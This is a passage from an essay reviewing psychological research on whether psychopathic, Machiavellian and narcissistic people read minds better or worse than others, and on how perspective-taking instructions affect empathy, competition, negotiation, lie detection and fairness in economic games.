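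This idea is plausible, but the results don't clearly single out over-mentalizing. Meanness had a slightly stronger relationship with under-mentalizing errors, though that relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, meaner people may have made fewer errors of both kinds. An earlier study by Sharp and Vanwoerden (2014) showed the same film to 342 adolescents in psychiatric care, and those with more callous traits made more over-mentalizing errors. Gillespie and Abu-Akel propose that psychopathic people come to rely on reasoning instead of emotion as they grow up, which would improve their accuracy. But Song and colleagues found that the deficit was slightly larger in adults than in younger people, and the difference was not significant.

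The questionnaire scores are also odd. These mostly female students averaged 44 out of a possible 57 on meanness, but only 26 on boldness. Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that their averages are higher than in some other community samples, and they cite one sample as similar. But that sample scored higher on boldness than on meanness, with averages of 49 and 36. Somebody may have reversed the scoring by mistake. If so, the true average for meanness would be 13, which seems more likely for a group of students, and the finding would also reverse, with meaner participants making more errors. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures, but anyone with the data could check quickly.

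Even if the scoring is correct, one study of 92 people can't outweigh 42 studies of 7,463, especially when its main results only just reached statistical significance. But it used the MASC, one of the better tests, and reported meanness separately from other psychopathic traits, which few of the pooled studies did. Callousness may therefore relate to mentalizing differently from the rest of psychopathy. A larger study with the same two measures could establish whether it does.

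### Do psychopathic people lack the ability or the habit?

Chang and colleagues argue that the main problem in psychopathy is a weaker tendency to think about other minds, rather than a weaker ability. The mentalizing tasks in the meta-analysis could easily miss this problem because they prompt people to do so.

Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers tested the idea in 2018 with men in maximum-security prisons. They used a computer task with an avatar dressed as an inmate, which Neuroscience News describes in *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic*. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* explains that in the standard version, the avatar stands in a room with dots on the walls. If one dot is in front of the avatar and one is behind it, the participant sees two dots and the avatar sees one. Participants tend to be slower and less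 accurate at saying how many dots they see themselves when the avatar sees a different number. Apparently they can't help taking the avatar's view into account, although it is irrelevant.

Psychopathic prisoners did not show this interference. But they could answer accurately from the avatar's point of view when the researchers told them to, and their own view then interfered about as much as it did for other prisoners. The men least affected by the avatar also tended to have more assault charges. This study was also small, with 22 psychopathic prisoners and 28 others according to Song and colleagues.

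It is also unclear whether the dot task measures mentalizing. An avatar that faces a wall may draw attention to that wall as an arrow would, in which case the prisoners may have been unusually good at ignoring a distraction. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* reviews the dispute and cites an experiment in which arrows and colored blocks also produced interference, though less than a human figure did. Other researchers found no automatic perspective-taking when they simplified the task. Even if people automatically register what the avatar sees, they don't have to work out what it believes or feels.

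Harma Meffert and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2013 brain-imaging study, which Keysers and Gazzola drew on to distinguish ability from propensity. A small group of psychopathic offenders watched short films in which one person's hand touched another's, sometimes affectionately and sometimes painfully. The offenders showed less activity than other men in brain regions that respond when people experience such touches themselves. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling.

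*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most earlier studies of emotion in psychopathic people only had them look at pictures. A weak response to the pictures may mean that they can't respond normally, that they were attending to something else, or that they had no reason to try.

Other studies suggest that asking psychopathic people to imagine another person's feelings is not always enough to produce a typical empathic response. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the checklist. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, regions involved in empathy became active when psychopathic men imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined somebody else in pain.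 In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024), 100 female students looked at pictures of injuries. The more callous students had a weaker brain response when they imagined the injury happening to another person, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves. PsyPost reported that Philip Deming and colleagues found reduced brain activity when psychopathic people took the perspective of a frightened person.

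These results conflict with Meffert's, perhaps because trying to feel what someone feels is a different task from imagining that person in pain. They are consistent with the dot task results, because a person can know that someone is in pain and still have a weak emotional response to it. For example, Carla could describe Tom's fear accurately while the empathy regions of her brain showed little activity.

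Psychopathic people therefore probably think about other minds less often than most people do unless something prompts them. Their ability to work out what others think is close to normal, though it may be slightly impaired. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which psychopathic adults could tell that one character loved something but had trouble judging whether two characters loved the same thing. Such difficulties with complicated judgments could explain their small average deficit on mentalizing tests. So could habit, if people who take little interest in other minds put less effort into questions about fictional ones. Researchers have not settled whether psychopathic people can share another person's feeling when they try.

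Baskin-Sommers also concludes that psychopaths consider other people's thoughts only when it helps them reach a goal. This would explain how they can be both manipulative and oblivious, but her experiment didn't test it. The prisoners took the avatar's perspective because a researcher told them to, not to get something they wanted. A better test would let them win money by predicting what another person was about to do, without telling them to consider that person's thoughts. If Baskin-Sommers is right, the psychopathic prisoners should do about as well as the others when money is at stake and worse when it isn't. A psychopathic colleague might then overlook Tom's fear for weeks but notice it when he wants someone to take his weekend shifts.

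## Machiavellianism, narcissism and the skilled manipulator

Machiavellianism fits the idea of the skilled manipulator better than psychopathy does, because Machiavellian people are supposed to be calculating, whereas psychopathic people are often impulsive. Yet Machiavellian people score about average or slightly below average on mentalizing tests, even though someone who plans ahead should benefit from knowing what others think. They also seem to lie more often than other people without lying any better.

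Psychologists have long measured Machiavellianism with the Mach-IV, a questionnaire that Richard Christie and Florence Geis published in 1970. Its 20 items cover deceitful tactics, cynical views of human nature and morality. Researchers often study Machiavellianism together with psychopathy and narcissism, and call the three the "dark triad". Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a need for admiration and a feeling of entitlement. All three traits vary by degree.

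### The evolutionary argument

In the late 1980s, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten popularized the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, according to which primates evolved much of their intelligence to deal with one another. An animal in a large group can gain by forming alliances, remembering who supports whom and deceiving rivals. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, points out that the term "Machiavellian intelligence" comes from evolutionary psychology, not personality research. But the psychologist Tamás Bereczkei has used the idea to argue that Machiavellian people have special abilities that help them exploit others.

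This doesn't follow from the hypothesis, which is about why a whole species has an ability. If humans evolved language partly to gossip, we still wouldn't expect the worst gossip in an office to have the largest vocabulary. If our ancestors competed by outwitting each other, everyone alive descends from the winners, including people who would never cheat anyone. The same ability also helps people cooperate and see through tricks.

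The shared name makes it easy to confuse Machiavellianism, the personality trait, with Machiavellian intelligence, the ability. Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013), in *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, describe the Mach-IV as a test of "Machiavellian Intelligence" competence. But people taking the test only rate how much they agree with statements about deceit and human nature, and someone can approve of deceit without being good at it.

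### Direct tests

Al Aïn and colleagues summarize mixed results from earlier research on adults. In 2007 Paal and Bereczkei used stories to test how well people could follow what characters thought about each other's thoughts, and found no correlation between Machiavellianism and performance. Lyons and colleagues used a similar task in 2010 and found a negative correlation. A minority of studies suggest that Machiavellian people are excellent mind readers, but this support is weaker than it looks, because one study that Al Aïn and colleagues cite as evidence of intact or even high ability, Richell's, tested psychopathic men rather than Machiavellian ones.

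Al Aïn and colleagues also gave the Eyes test and the Mach-IV to 107 French adults aged 18 to 30. The correlation was −.25, so more Machiavellian people tended to score lower on the Eyes test. With a sample this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.06 to −.42.

The link came mainly from cynicism, which correlated −.30 with Eyes scores. Approval of deceitful tactics correlated −.12, which was not significant. Both subscales were unreliable, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but people who favored deceit showed no sign of doing better on the test.

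Alexithymia, difficulty recognizing one's own emotions, may explain part of the result. It correlated .42 with Machiavellianism and −.26 with Eyes scores. Adjusting for alexithymia with these figures shrinks the correlation between Machiavellianism and the Eyes test to about −.16, which is no longer significant. Machiavellian people may therefore have some trouble naming emotions, including their own, but still be about as good as anyone else at working out what people believe or intend.

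### Self-rated empathy

Most of the larger studies rely on questionnaires. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants, all of whom rated their own empathy.

| Trait | Correlation with self-rated cognitive empathy | Correlation with self-rated affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.089 (−.145 to −.032) | −.291 (−.324 to −.257) |
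| Narcissism | .061 (−.036 to .158) | −.134 (−.195 to −.073) |
| Psychopathy | −.229 (−.352 to −.106) | −.347 (−.429 to −.265) |

Machiavellian people fairly consistently say that other people's feelings don't move them much. Their ratings of how well they understand people differ far less from everyone else's. Shukla and Upadhyay write that every study found a negative link between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy, but their table includes one with a positive correlation of .13. Of the ten studies, five found a significant negative correlation, one found a significant positive one, and four found no significant link.

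These figures are weak evidence about skill, because self-ratings barely correlate with test performance. Self-ratings may also understate callous people's ability. Psychopathic traits correlate at −.229 with self-ratings, but at −.126 with the performance tasks in Song's meta-analysis. One study with an extreme correlation of −.57 explains part of that gap, and a lack of interest in others' views may explain the rest.

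Narcissism probably biases self-ratings in the opposite direction. Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, reviewed 23 studies and found that most of the correlations between narcissism and cognitive empathy were positive, while about 80% of those for Machiavellianism were negative. But when researchers gave narcissistic people tasks as well as questionnaires, their task scores were in the normal range despite their high opinion of themselves. According to *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, narcissistic people also overstate their intelligence more than others do, although narcissism is unrelated to performance on IQ tests.

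### Dark empaths

An average correlation near zero could still hide a group of people who are both callous and perceptive. In *The Dark Empath* (2021), Heym, Kibowski and colleagues looked for such a group among 991 students, online volunteers and paid online workers. Participants rated themselves on the three dark traits and on five kinds of empathy, two cognitive and three affective. The researchers then used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. One test of fit favored five groups, but the smallest would have contained under 2% of participants, so they chose four.

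Researchers sorted 991 people into four groups by their dark traits and empathy. The 175 "dark empaths" scored high on both, while another 128 people had strong dark traits and low empathy. The other two groups had weaker dark traits: 357 "empaths" with high empathy and 331 "typicals" with average empathy. In one part of the research, 301 participants also reported how often they had hurt people indirectly over the past year.

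| Group | Number of people | Social exclusion | Malicious humor | Guilt induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traits, low empathy | 17 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| Dark empaths | 31 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Typicals | 117 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Empaths | 136 | 14.2 | 11.8 | 8.3 |

The dark empaths made people feel guilty somewhat more often than typicals did, and probably used more malicious humor, but they were much closer to typicals than to the callous group with low empathy. They were also more outgoing than typicals and more agreeable than the low-empathy group. This evidence suggests that among people with dark traits, those with more empathy are less aggressive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that empathy makes manipulators more dangerous.

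Nobody tested whether dark empaths are good at reading people, so they may only believe that they are. In another part of the research, they scored higher on grandiosity than the low-empathy group, although the difference did not survive a stricter statistical test. People with an inflated view of themselves would probably claim unusual insight. Some participants may also have agreed with most statements put to them, which would raise their scores on both dark traits and empathy.

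Their high affective empathy is another problem, because the skilled manipulator is supposed to understand feelings without sharing them. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* (Galán, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) found a group closer to that description. The study gave questionnaires to 324 adults, most of them in Spain, and added sadism to the three dark traits. The group, which had only 14 people, combined strong dark traits with high cognitive empathy but without a comparable rise in affective empathy.

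Those 14 reported more online monitoring and control of their partners than people with weaker dark traits did. They also averaged higher than the 88 people with dark traits and low empathy, but not significantly, and the two groups reported similar levels of psychological violence. Galán and colleagues describe the group of 14 as provisional and did not measure whether anyone used empathy to manipulate a partner. In their whole sample, self-rated cognitive empathy was unrelated to every dark trait (correlations between −.03 and .03). If the two are independent, some people will have a lot of both by chance, and they need not form a distinct type. Such people surely exist, and emotional knowledge may make some of them more harmful, but a study would have to test their skill to show that it does.

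### Do manipulative people lie better?

Lying well should be one of the main advantages of a skilled manipulator. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 75 adults in groups of five. The participants first recorded their opinions on topics such as nuclear power and animal testing. On each turn, a tablet told one player whether to lie or tell the truth about one of their opinions. The player spoke for 20 to 30 seconds, and the other four judged whether the statement was true. The best liars and the best judges could each win £50.

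None of the three dark traits predicted how well people lied or how well they caught others lying. The study was too small to rule out a modest advantage, but earlier research points the same way. Wright and colleagues describe a few experiments in which Machiavellian people lied more convincingly and others in which they didn't, and cite a meta-analysis that found no evidence of greater skill. They also cite studies in which psychopathic people rated their own lying ability higher than other people rated theirs, though these ratings may not have been accurate. People in general seem to be poor judges of how well they lie. In *What makes a good liar?*, participants' confidence in their lying did not match their ability well.

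*Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a Romanian study in which 80 prisoners and 60 other adults played a similar game. Prisoners with stronger dark traits were worse at detecting lies, but dark traits made no difference among the other adults. The popular belief that manipulators are quick to spot manipulation therefore has little support. Prisoners who had trouble describing their own feelings also told less convincing lies.

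There is better evidence that Machiavellian people lie more often, though it too relies on self-report. In diary studies that Wright and colleagues cite, Machiavellian people reported telling more lies than others did. Some of that difference could come from a greater willingness to admit to lying, but the finding is consistent with Wright's experiment, in which Machiavellianism correlated .38 with regarding lies as acceptable.

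### Manipulation without special insight

Most people are so bad at spotting lies that a liar needs little skill. The judges in Wright's experiment were right 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. We calculate from the published figures that they believed about 51% of the lies and 54% of the true statements.

Suppose lies in Ruth's office succeed half the time. Her colleague Greg tells ten a week to get out of work, and Ruth tells one. Greg will get away with about five, while Ruth would get away with only one even if everybody believed her. Greg gains more because he is willing to lie more often. He will also get caught more often, so this approach works best on strangers, or on people who don't talk to each other about him.

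Greg can find easy targets in the same way. If he asks six colleagues to cover for him and only Tom agrees, he can go back to Tom next time. He needs to remember who agreed, but he doesn't have to know that Tom is afraid of losing his job. Manipulators may find trusting people this way, but none of the experiments on lying tested it, because the players couldn't choose whom to deceive.

Some tactics, such as flattery and threats, also work on many people with little tailoring, because most of us like compliments and dislike being shouted at. Duradoni and colleagues suggest that Machiavellian and psychopathic people rely on methods such as seduction and intimidation because these don't depend on empathy. This fits the evidence, but the studies they reviewed did not observe anyone manipulating people.

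Low guilt could make people more willing to lie, or it could make their lies more convincing by removing signs of unease. Wright's results give little support to the second possibility. People who considered lying more acceptable did lie somewhat better (*r* = .25), but they did not report significantly less guilt or anxiety while lying. Wright and colleagues suggest they may have had more practice. Inverse's *Psychopaths Aren't Better At Lying, Just Better at Learning How* describes an experiment in which people with psychopathic traits were no better at lying to begin with but improved quickly over a couple of training sessions, while others barely improved. Frequent liars might therefore become good at lying without starting with any special understanding of other people. But if practice helped a great deal, Machiavellian people should by now be noticeably better liars than other people.

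Manipulative people don't have higher general intelligence either. In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, intelligence correlated .02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and neither correlation was significant. The −.08 correlation with psychopathy came mainly from impulsive and criminal behavior, while charm and manipulation were unrelated to intelligence. Results for verbal intelligence were much the same. The figures for Machiavellianism come from only 15 samples, but they make a large advantage in intelligence unlikely.

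The meta-analysis also finds no convincing evidence for the assumption that people with dark traits manipulate others successfully. Greg's methods may get him a few free afternoons but later make him miss a promotion. A lying game can't settle whether such people succeed, because players don't have to deal with the people they deceive afterwards. Economic games played for money are a better test, especially if the same players meet again and can punish each other.

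## What happens when people are told to take another's perspective

Greg tells more lies than Ruth, but they differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how thinking about Tom's mind affects either one. Psychologists avoid this problem by randomly giving people different instructions before they hear about, compete with or bargain with somebody. Some have to imagine what the other person is thinking, some have to imagine what that person is feeling, and others have to stay objective or concentrate on their own side.

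The brief instructions in these experiments change what people attend to, which is closer to what Keysers and Gazzola call propensity than to skill. They won't make anyone a better mind reader and aren't meant to, unlike the months-long courses that some researchers have tested. The effect of the instructions depends heavily on who the other person is. People who keep in mind the feelings of someone in trouble care more about that person than people who shut those feelings out, but people who think about a rival's point of view can become greedier.

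### Imagining the feelings of someone in need

The psychologist Daniel Batson used such instructions for decades to study whether people ever help someone for that person's own sake. In a typical experiment from 1997, participants listened to a broadcast interview with a person in distress. One group tried to imagine how that person felt about what had happened, another tried to imagine how they themselves would feel, and a third tried to stay detached. The first two groups reported more empathic concern than the third.

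For a long time it was unclear whether results like this meant that imagining the person's feelings raised concern above its usual level or that staying detached lowered it. Researchers can tell these apart only if they include a group that gets no instructions, as McCullough explains in *Empathy* (2019). McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, including McCullough, collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including some with such a group, for their meta-analysis *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020). In the table, *g* is the difference between two groups' average concern in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

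| Comparison | Number of comparisons | *g* | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other's feelings vs. stay objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine oneself in the situation vs. stay objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instructions vs. stay objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the other's feelings vs. no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

Most of the effect comes from the instruction to stay objective, which lowers concern. The average person given no instructions reported more concern than about two thirds of those who tried to stay detached. Imagining the victim's feelings raised concern almost no further than giving no instructions. If Tom told Ruth that he was about to lose his home, she would probably feel about as sorry for him whether or not somebody had asked her to imagine how he felt, but less sorry if she told herself to be professional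 about it.

This partly supports the hopeful view of mentalizing, because people who stop considering a victim's feelings care less. But it also suggests that most people already consider those feelings when they hear about someone in trouble, so telling them to do so achieves little. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that the participants were mostly Western students and usually learned about a single victim who seemed to deserve help. A few experiments suggest that the instructions raise concern among people who are normally less agreeable or sympathetic. That would matter a lot here because those people are the most likely to exploit others, but few studies have measured the effect on them.

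Many laboratories have found that people who imagine a victim's feelings report more concern than people who stay objective, though the difference is usually smaller than Batson found. In the 24 comparisons from papers with Batson as first author, *g* averages about 1.1, and no group had more than 54 people. In the 11 comparisons with at least 100 people in each group, it averages about 0.35. McAuliffe and colleagues also found more statistically significant results than studies of this size should produce, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished. One of their corrections for this bias shrinks the effect to 0.05. They consider that correction too severe, and they are probably right, because the comparison between no instructions and staying objective shows less sign of bias and still gives a moderate effect. A preregistered experiment with 657 people also found a gap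 of 0.69 between imagining the victim's feelings and staying objective.

All these figures are people's ratings of their own feelings. People who have just been told to stay detached may be reluctant to admit feeling tender, so the true gap could be smaller. Concern also doesn't always lead people to help, and when it does, the help can be unfair. In a 1995 experiment by Batson's group, people who had imagined a needy person's feelings were more likely to favor that person unfairly than people who had stayed objective.

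### Thinking about a rival

In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied people who, unlike the listeners to the broadcasts, were competing with the person they were thinking about. The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes one of their experiments, in which participants had to divide a limited supply of high-quality chocolate chips in a cookie-baking contest. Half considered only how much it would be fair for them to take. The other half thought about what would be fair for the others and wrote down a fair share for everyone.

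People who had thought about the others said a smaller share was fair for themselves than people who had not, but they then took more chips. Their answers about fairness alone would have suggested that considering others makes people less selfish.

Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. Suppose Ruth and Greg can both claim money from a small training budget. If Ruth thinks only about the course she wants, she may ask for roughly what it costs. If she considers what Greg is planning, she may suspect that he will ask for as much as he can get, and inflate her own claim so as not to lose out. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, by the same three researchers, says that perspective-taking can bring to mind "cynical theories" about how others will behave, especially in competition. The effect was weaker when participants were cooperating, as one would expect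 if suspicion causes it.

The suspicion was also exaggerated. According to Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, participants in the 2006 experiments who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be. They were defending themselves against more selfishness than they faced, so it's hard to call this a case of skilled mind reading leading to exploitation. An accurate mind reader in Ruth's position might have realized that Greg wanted only a cheap online course.

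Jason Pierce and colleagues reported in 2013 that thinking about a rival's perspective can also lead to cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes an experiment in which participants recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, then reported how many anagrams they had solved. Anyone who claimed more than two was exaggerating. Among participants who had taken the other person's perspective, those who had recalled a competitor were more likely to exaggerate. Pierce's team found a similar pattern in another experiment and concluded that perspective-taking increases unethical behavior in competition but not in cooperation.

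They suggest that people may cheat to avoid being exploited. This explains the chocolate chips better than it explains the anagrams. If the remembered rival had no stake in the word puzzle, overstating one's score gave no protection against them. Perhaps thinking about the rival's mind made people feel more competitive, and they still felt that way during a task that had nothing to do with the rival.

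Considering other people's point of view can cause resentment even when they aren't competing. In four experiments on group work, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) found that people who had done a large share of the work were less satisfied, and less keen to work with the group again, after they had considered what the others had contributed. If Ruth wrote most of a report, thinking carefully about what Greg did will remind her that he did very little, so she can end up liking him less without misjudging him.

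Each of these findings comes from a single research team. Pierce's experiments lend some support to Epley's, since they also found worse behavior among people who thought about a competitor's perspective, but they measured something different. The evidence would be more convincing if an independent team repeated the chocolate-chip contest with several hundred people and added a group given no instructions. People in a contest may already be wondering what their rivals will do. If so, the instruction to focus on themselves may have made participants less greedy than usual, much as Batson's instruction to stay objective made people less sympathetic.

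### Thoughts or feelings in a negotiation

Ruth can have more of the chocolate chips only if Greg has fewer, but most negotiations also offer some way for both sides to gain, and knowing what the other side wants can help people find it. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) tested whether negotiators do better by considering an opponent's thoughts or an opponent's feelings.

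In one experiment, 76 pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a gas station. The buyer's maximum price was below the owner's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the owner was selling to pay for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. If the buyer found out about the trip, they could settle on a lower price with a promise of work. Before negotiating, some buyers read an instruction to try to understand the owner's thoughts, interests and purposes. Others read one about the owner's feelings, and a control group concentrated on their own role.

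Buyers who considered the owner's thoughts reached a deal 76% of the time, compared with 54% for those who considered the owner's feelings and 39% for the control group. Owners were happiest with how they were treated by buyers who considered their feelings, rating it 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.7 for buyers who considered their thoughts and 5.0 for the control group.

A second experiment measured how much each side gained. In 73 pairs, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues for points. A high bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate, while a low one was worth only 1,600 to the recruiter. The values were reversed for vacation time. If they split both issues evenly, each would get about 2,800 points. If the candidate got the bonus and the recruiter got the vacation terms, each would get 4,000. Only the recruiters received special instructions.

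| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint points | Pairs that reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Imagine the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

When recruiters imagined the candidate's thoughts, the two sides together scored 1,189 more points than in the control group. The recruiters got 705 of those points and the candidates got 484, so the recruiters' gain did not come at the candidates' expense. When recruiters imagined the candidate's feelings, the joint total also seems to have risen, but the candidates got more than the whole increase, leaving the recruiters with fewer points than those in the control group.

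Experiments by Galinsky and colleagues show that considering an opponent's thoughts works better than concentrating on one's own role. Part of that gap may come from telling the control group to focus on themselves, because these experiments, like the chocolate-chip contest, had no group without instructions. The researchers also conclude that considering an opponent's thoughts works better than considering their feelings, but the evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. Buyers who considered thoughts did not reach significantly more deals than those who considered feelings, and the difference in joint points was not significant either. Recruiters who imagined feelings did not do significantly worse for themselves than the control group.

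After 70 students had negotiated over the gas station, Galinsky's team also gave them a questionnaire about their habits. Pairs who said they usually tried to see other people's side were more likely to have made a deal, and the buyer's habit was the one that mattered. Such questionnaires measure skill poorly, but habit is more relevant here.

All these participants were business students on negotiation courses, and the contrast between thoughts and feelings comes from this one team. The general finding that perspective-taking helps both sides has broader support. Eyal and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Trötschel's group and later work by members of Galinsky's own team.

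Considering an opponent's feelings may also prevent the suspicion that Epley's group observed. Galinsky and colleagues cite Batson's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Players who felt empathy for their opponent tended to cooperate, even when they knew the opponent had already betrayed them. A manipulative opponent could take advantage of this generosity. Researchers could compare the effects directly by repeating the chocolate-chip contest with one group that imagines the rivals' thoughts and another that imagines their feelings.

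### Does perspective-taking make people more accurate?

Most people assume that imagining themselves in someone's position helps them understand that person. Eyal and colleagues described several tests of social judgment to 336 people online, and 68% predicted that participants who tried to take the other person's perspective would score higher. The researchers then tested that prediction in 25 experiments.

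The first 15 experiments used standard tests, including the Eyes test, photographs of faces and postures, videos of real and fake smiles, and a lie-detection task. Participants told to take the other person's perspective reported more effort and took longer to answer, so they evidently followed the instruction. But they were slightly less accurate than people given no instructions (*d* = −0.26), with the average perspective-taker doing worse than about 60% of the control group. Perspective-taking significantly lowered accuracy in three experiments and significantly raised it in one.

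Participants in these tests knew nothing about the strangers in the pictures, so they had little basis for their judgments. The next nine experiments were closer to ordinary life. People predicted which activities their partner would enjoy, what opinions their partner held or, after a short conversation, which jokes a stranger would find funny. Those who took the other person's perspective again made slightly larger errors (*d* = 0.16). The harm may be too small to matter much in practice, but with over 1,900 people in the two sets of experiments, a substantial benefit is very unlikely.

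The instructions did make people less egocentric. In an adult version of the Sally task, a girl puts her violin in one container, and her sister moves it while the girl is out. Participants who took the girl's perspective thought it less likely that she would look where the violin really was. Being less egocentric makes people more accurate only when the other person's view differs from their own. Eyal and colleagues cite a study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their spouse agreed with them.

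One earlier experiment found that perspective-taking did improve accuracy. Gilin and colleagues (2013) found that people who considered potential partners' thoughts were better at telling generous partners from selfish ones than people who considered their feelings. But the partners were hypothetical, so the researchers could not check participants' judgments against actual behavior. They counted a judgment as accurate if it matched their own.

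These results help explain why thinking about a rival can do harm. When people set aside their own view, they have to replace it with something, and if they know little about the other person, they may rely on assumptions about people in that position. In a contest, the obvious assumption is that everyone is selfish. Greater accuracy might correct that assumption, but Epley, who worked on both the 2006 and the 2018 experiments, found no gain in accuracy from taking another's perspective.

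The experiments also raise the question of why Galinsky's negotiators did better after considering their opponents' thoughts. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective-taking may have made them more willing to cooperate or to use what they already knew about the other side. Another possibility is that it made them ask more questions. In the last of the 25 experiments, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's views through conversation, but not when they only imagined them. The buyers in the gas-station exercise had 50 minutes face to face with the owner, so a buyer who wondered why the owner wanted to sell could ask and hear about the boat.

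## Fairness in economic games, genuine and strategic

A negotiator who offers a fair deal may want the other side to do well or may expect them to reject anything worse. Economists separate these motives with two games, one in which the other player can refuse an offer and one in which they can't. Preschoolers who understand false beliefs tend to make fairer offers when their partner can refuse, but not consistently when the partner can't. Among adults, selfish people change their behavior most when they could be punished, and they don't seem to need special insight into other people's minds to do it.

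### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. Sally and Hill (2006) report from earlier research in *The development of interpersonal strategy* that most people refuse less than about a third of the total, although a person who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. The average offer is 40–45% in the ultimatum game and 20–25% in the dictator game.

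The drop suggests that much of the fairness in ultimatum offers is strategic, meaning it disappears when nobody can punish unfairness. A person's strategic fairness is their ultimatum offer minus their dictator offer. Suppose Greg, who is entirely selfish, has ten dollars to divide with a stranger and knows how likely people are to accept each offer.

| Greg's offer | What he keeps if the stranger accepts | Chance of acceptance | Expected earnings |
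|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | .4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6 | .9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |

Greg offers 4 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game, so his strategic fairness is 4. Ruth gives 5 in both games because she thinks it is right, so hers is 0. Judged only by their ultimatum offers, they would seem almost equally fair, although Greg chose his solely by predicting what people would accept. If he wrongly believed that nine in ten people would accept 2, he would offer 2 and earn 3.2 on average, so better mind reading would make him behave more fairly. But if he wrongly believed that people refuse anything below half, learning the truth would lower his offer from 5 to 4.

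The subtraction can mislead, because someone who gives nothing in either game scores 0, just as Ruth does. Dictator offers aren't a pure measure of generosity either. Sally and Hill cite experiments in which people gave less when even the experimenter couldn't find out what they had given, so some apparently genuine fairness probably comes from a wish to look good.

### False beliefs and children's offers

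In *Theory of Mind Enhances Preference for Fairness* (Takagishi, Kameshima and colleagues, 2010), 34 pairs of Japanese preschoolers played the ultimatum game once with ten candies. The proposer put the candies on a divided tray, and the other child could tip them down to both players or drop them all into a black box. The 23 proposers who passed the Sally task offered 4.70 candies on average, and the 11 who failed offered 2.64. Age did not explain the difference.

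The researchers suggest that children who passed foresaw how a partner would react to a stingy offer. But there was no dictator game, so the extra candies could also reflect kindness. The children also sat face to face, with two adults in the room, so some may have wanted the adults' approval. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 34 other preschoolers how a classmate would feel about getting two candies out of ten. Ten of the 12 who passed the Sally task chose an angry face, but so did 15 of the 22 who failed. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance, and most of the children who failed could evidently foresee anger.

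Takagishi, Koizumi and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Cognitive and Emotional Perspective Taking in Economic Decision Making*, confirmed the main result with 146 preschoolers. Children with a better understanding of beliefs offered more, while understanding emotions made no difference. This is a little odd if children raise their offers because they expect anger. Perhaps they only need to realize that the other child may reject a low offer.

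Sally and Hill's experiment is more informative because their 70 children played both games, for points they could exchange for stickers. Eighteen were autistic, and the others were aged six, eight or ten. In the first round of the dictator game, autistic and non-autistic children gave similar amounts. In the first round of the ultimatum game, more than half of the non-autistic children offered an even split, while most autistic children offered half or nothing.

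Among all the children, most of those who passed a second-order false-belief test began the ultimatum game by offering an even split, while most of those who failed offered nothing or one point. Judging from the pass rates, only about 13 children failed, eight of them autistic and four aged six, so it is hard to separate mentalizing from autism and age. The link also faded quickly, since a child who can't foresee a refusal can still learn from one. The children's partner, who was working with the researchers, refused every offer below half, and by the second round the autistic children's offers looked much like everyone else's.

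The same children played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Autistic children who failed the Sally task mostly responded at random to their partner's last move. Those who passed tended to betray partners who had betrayed them and take advantage of partners who had cooperated. Yet across the whole sample, children who passed the second-order test cooperated more. Understanding the partner seems to have made the children's choices less random without making every child kinder.

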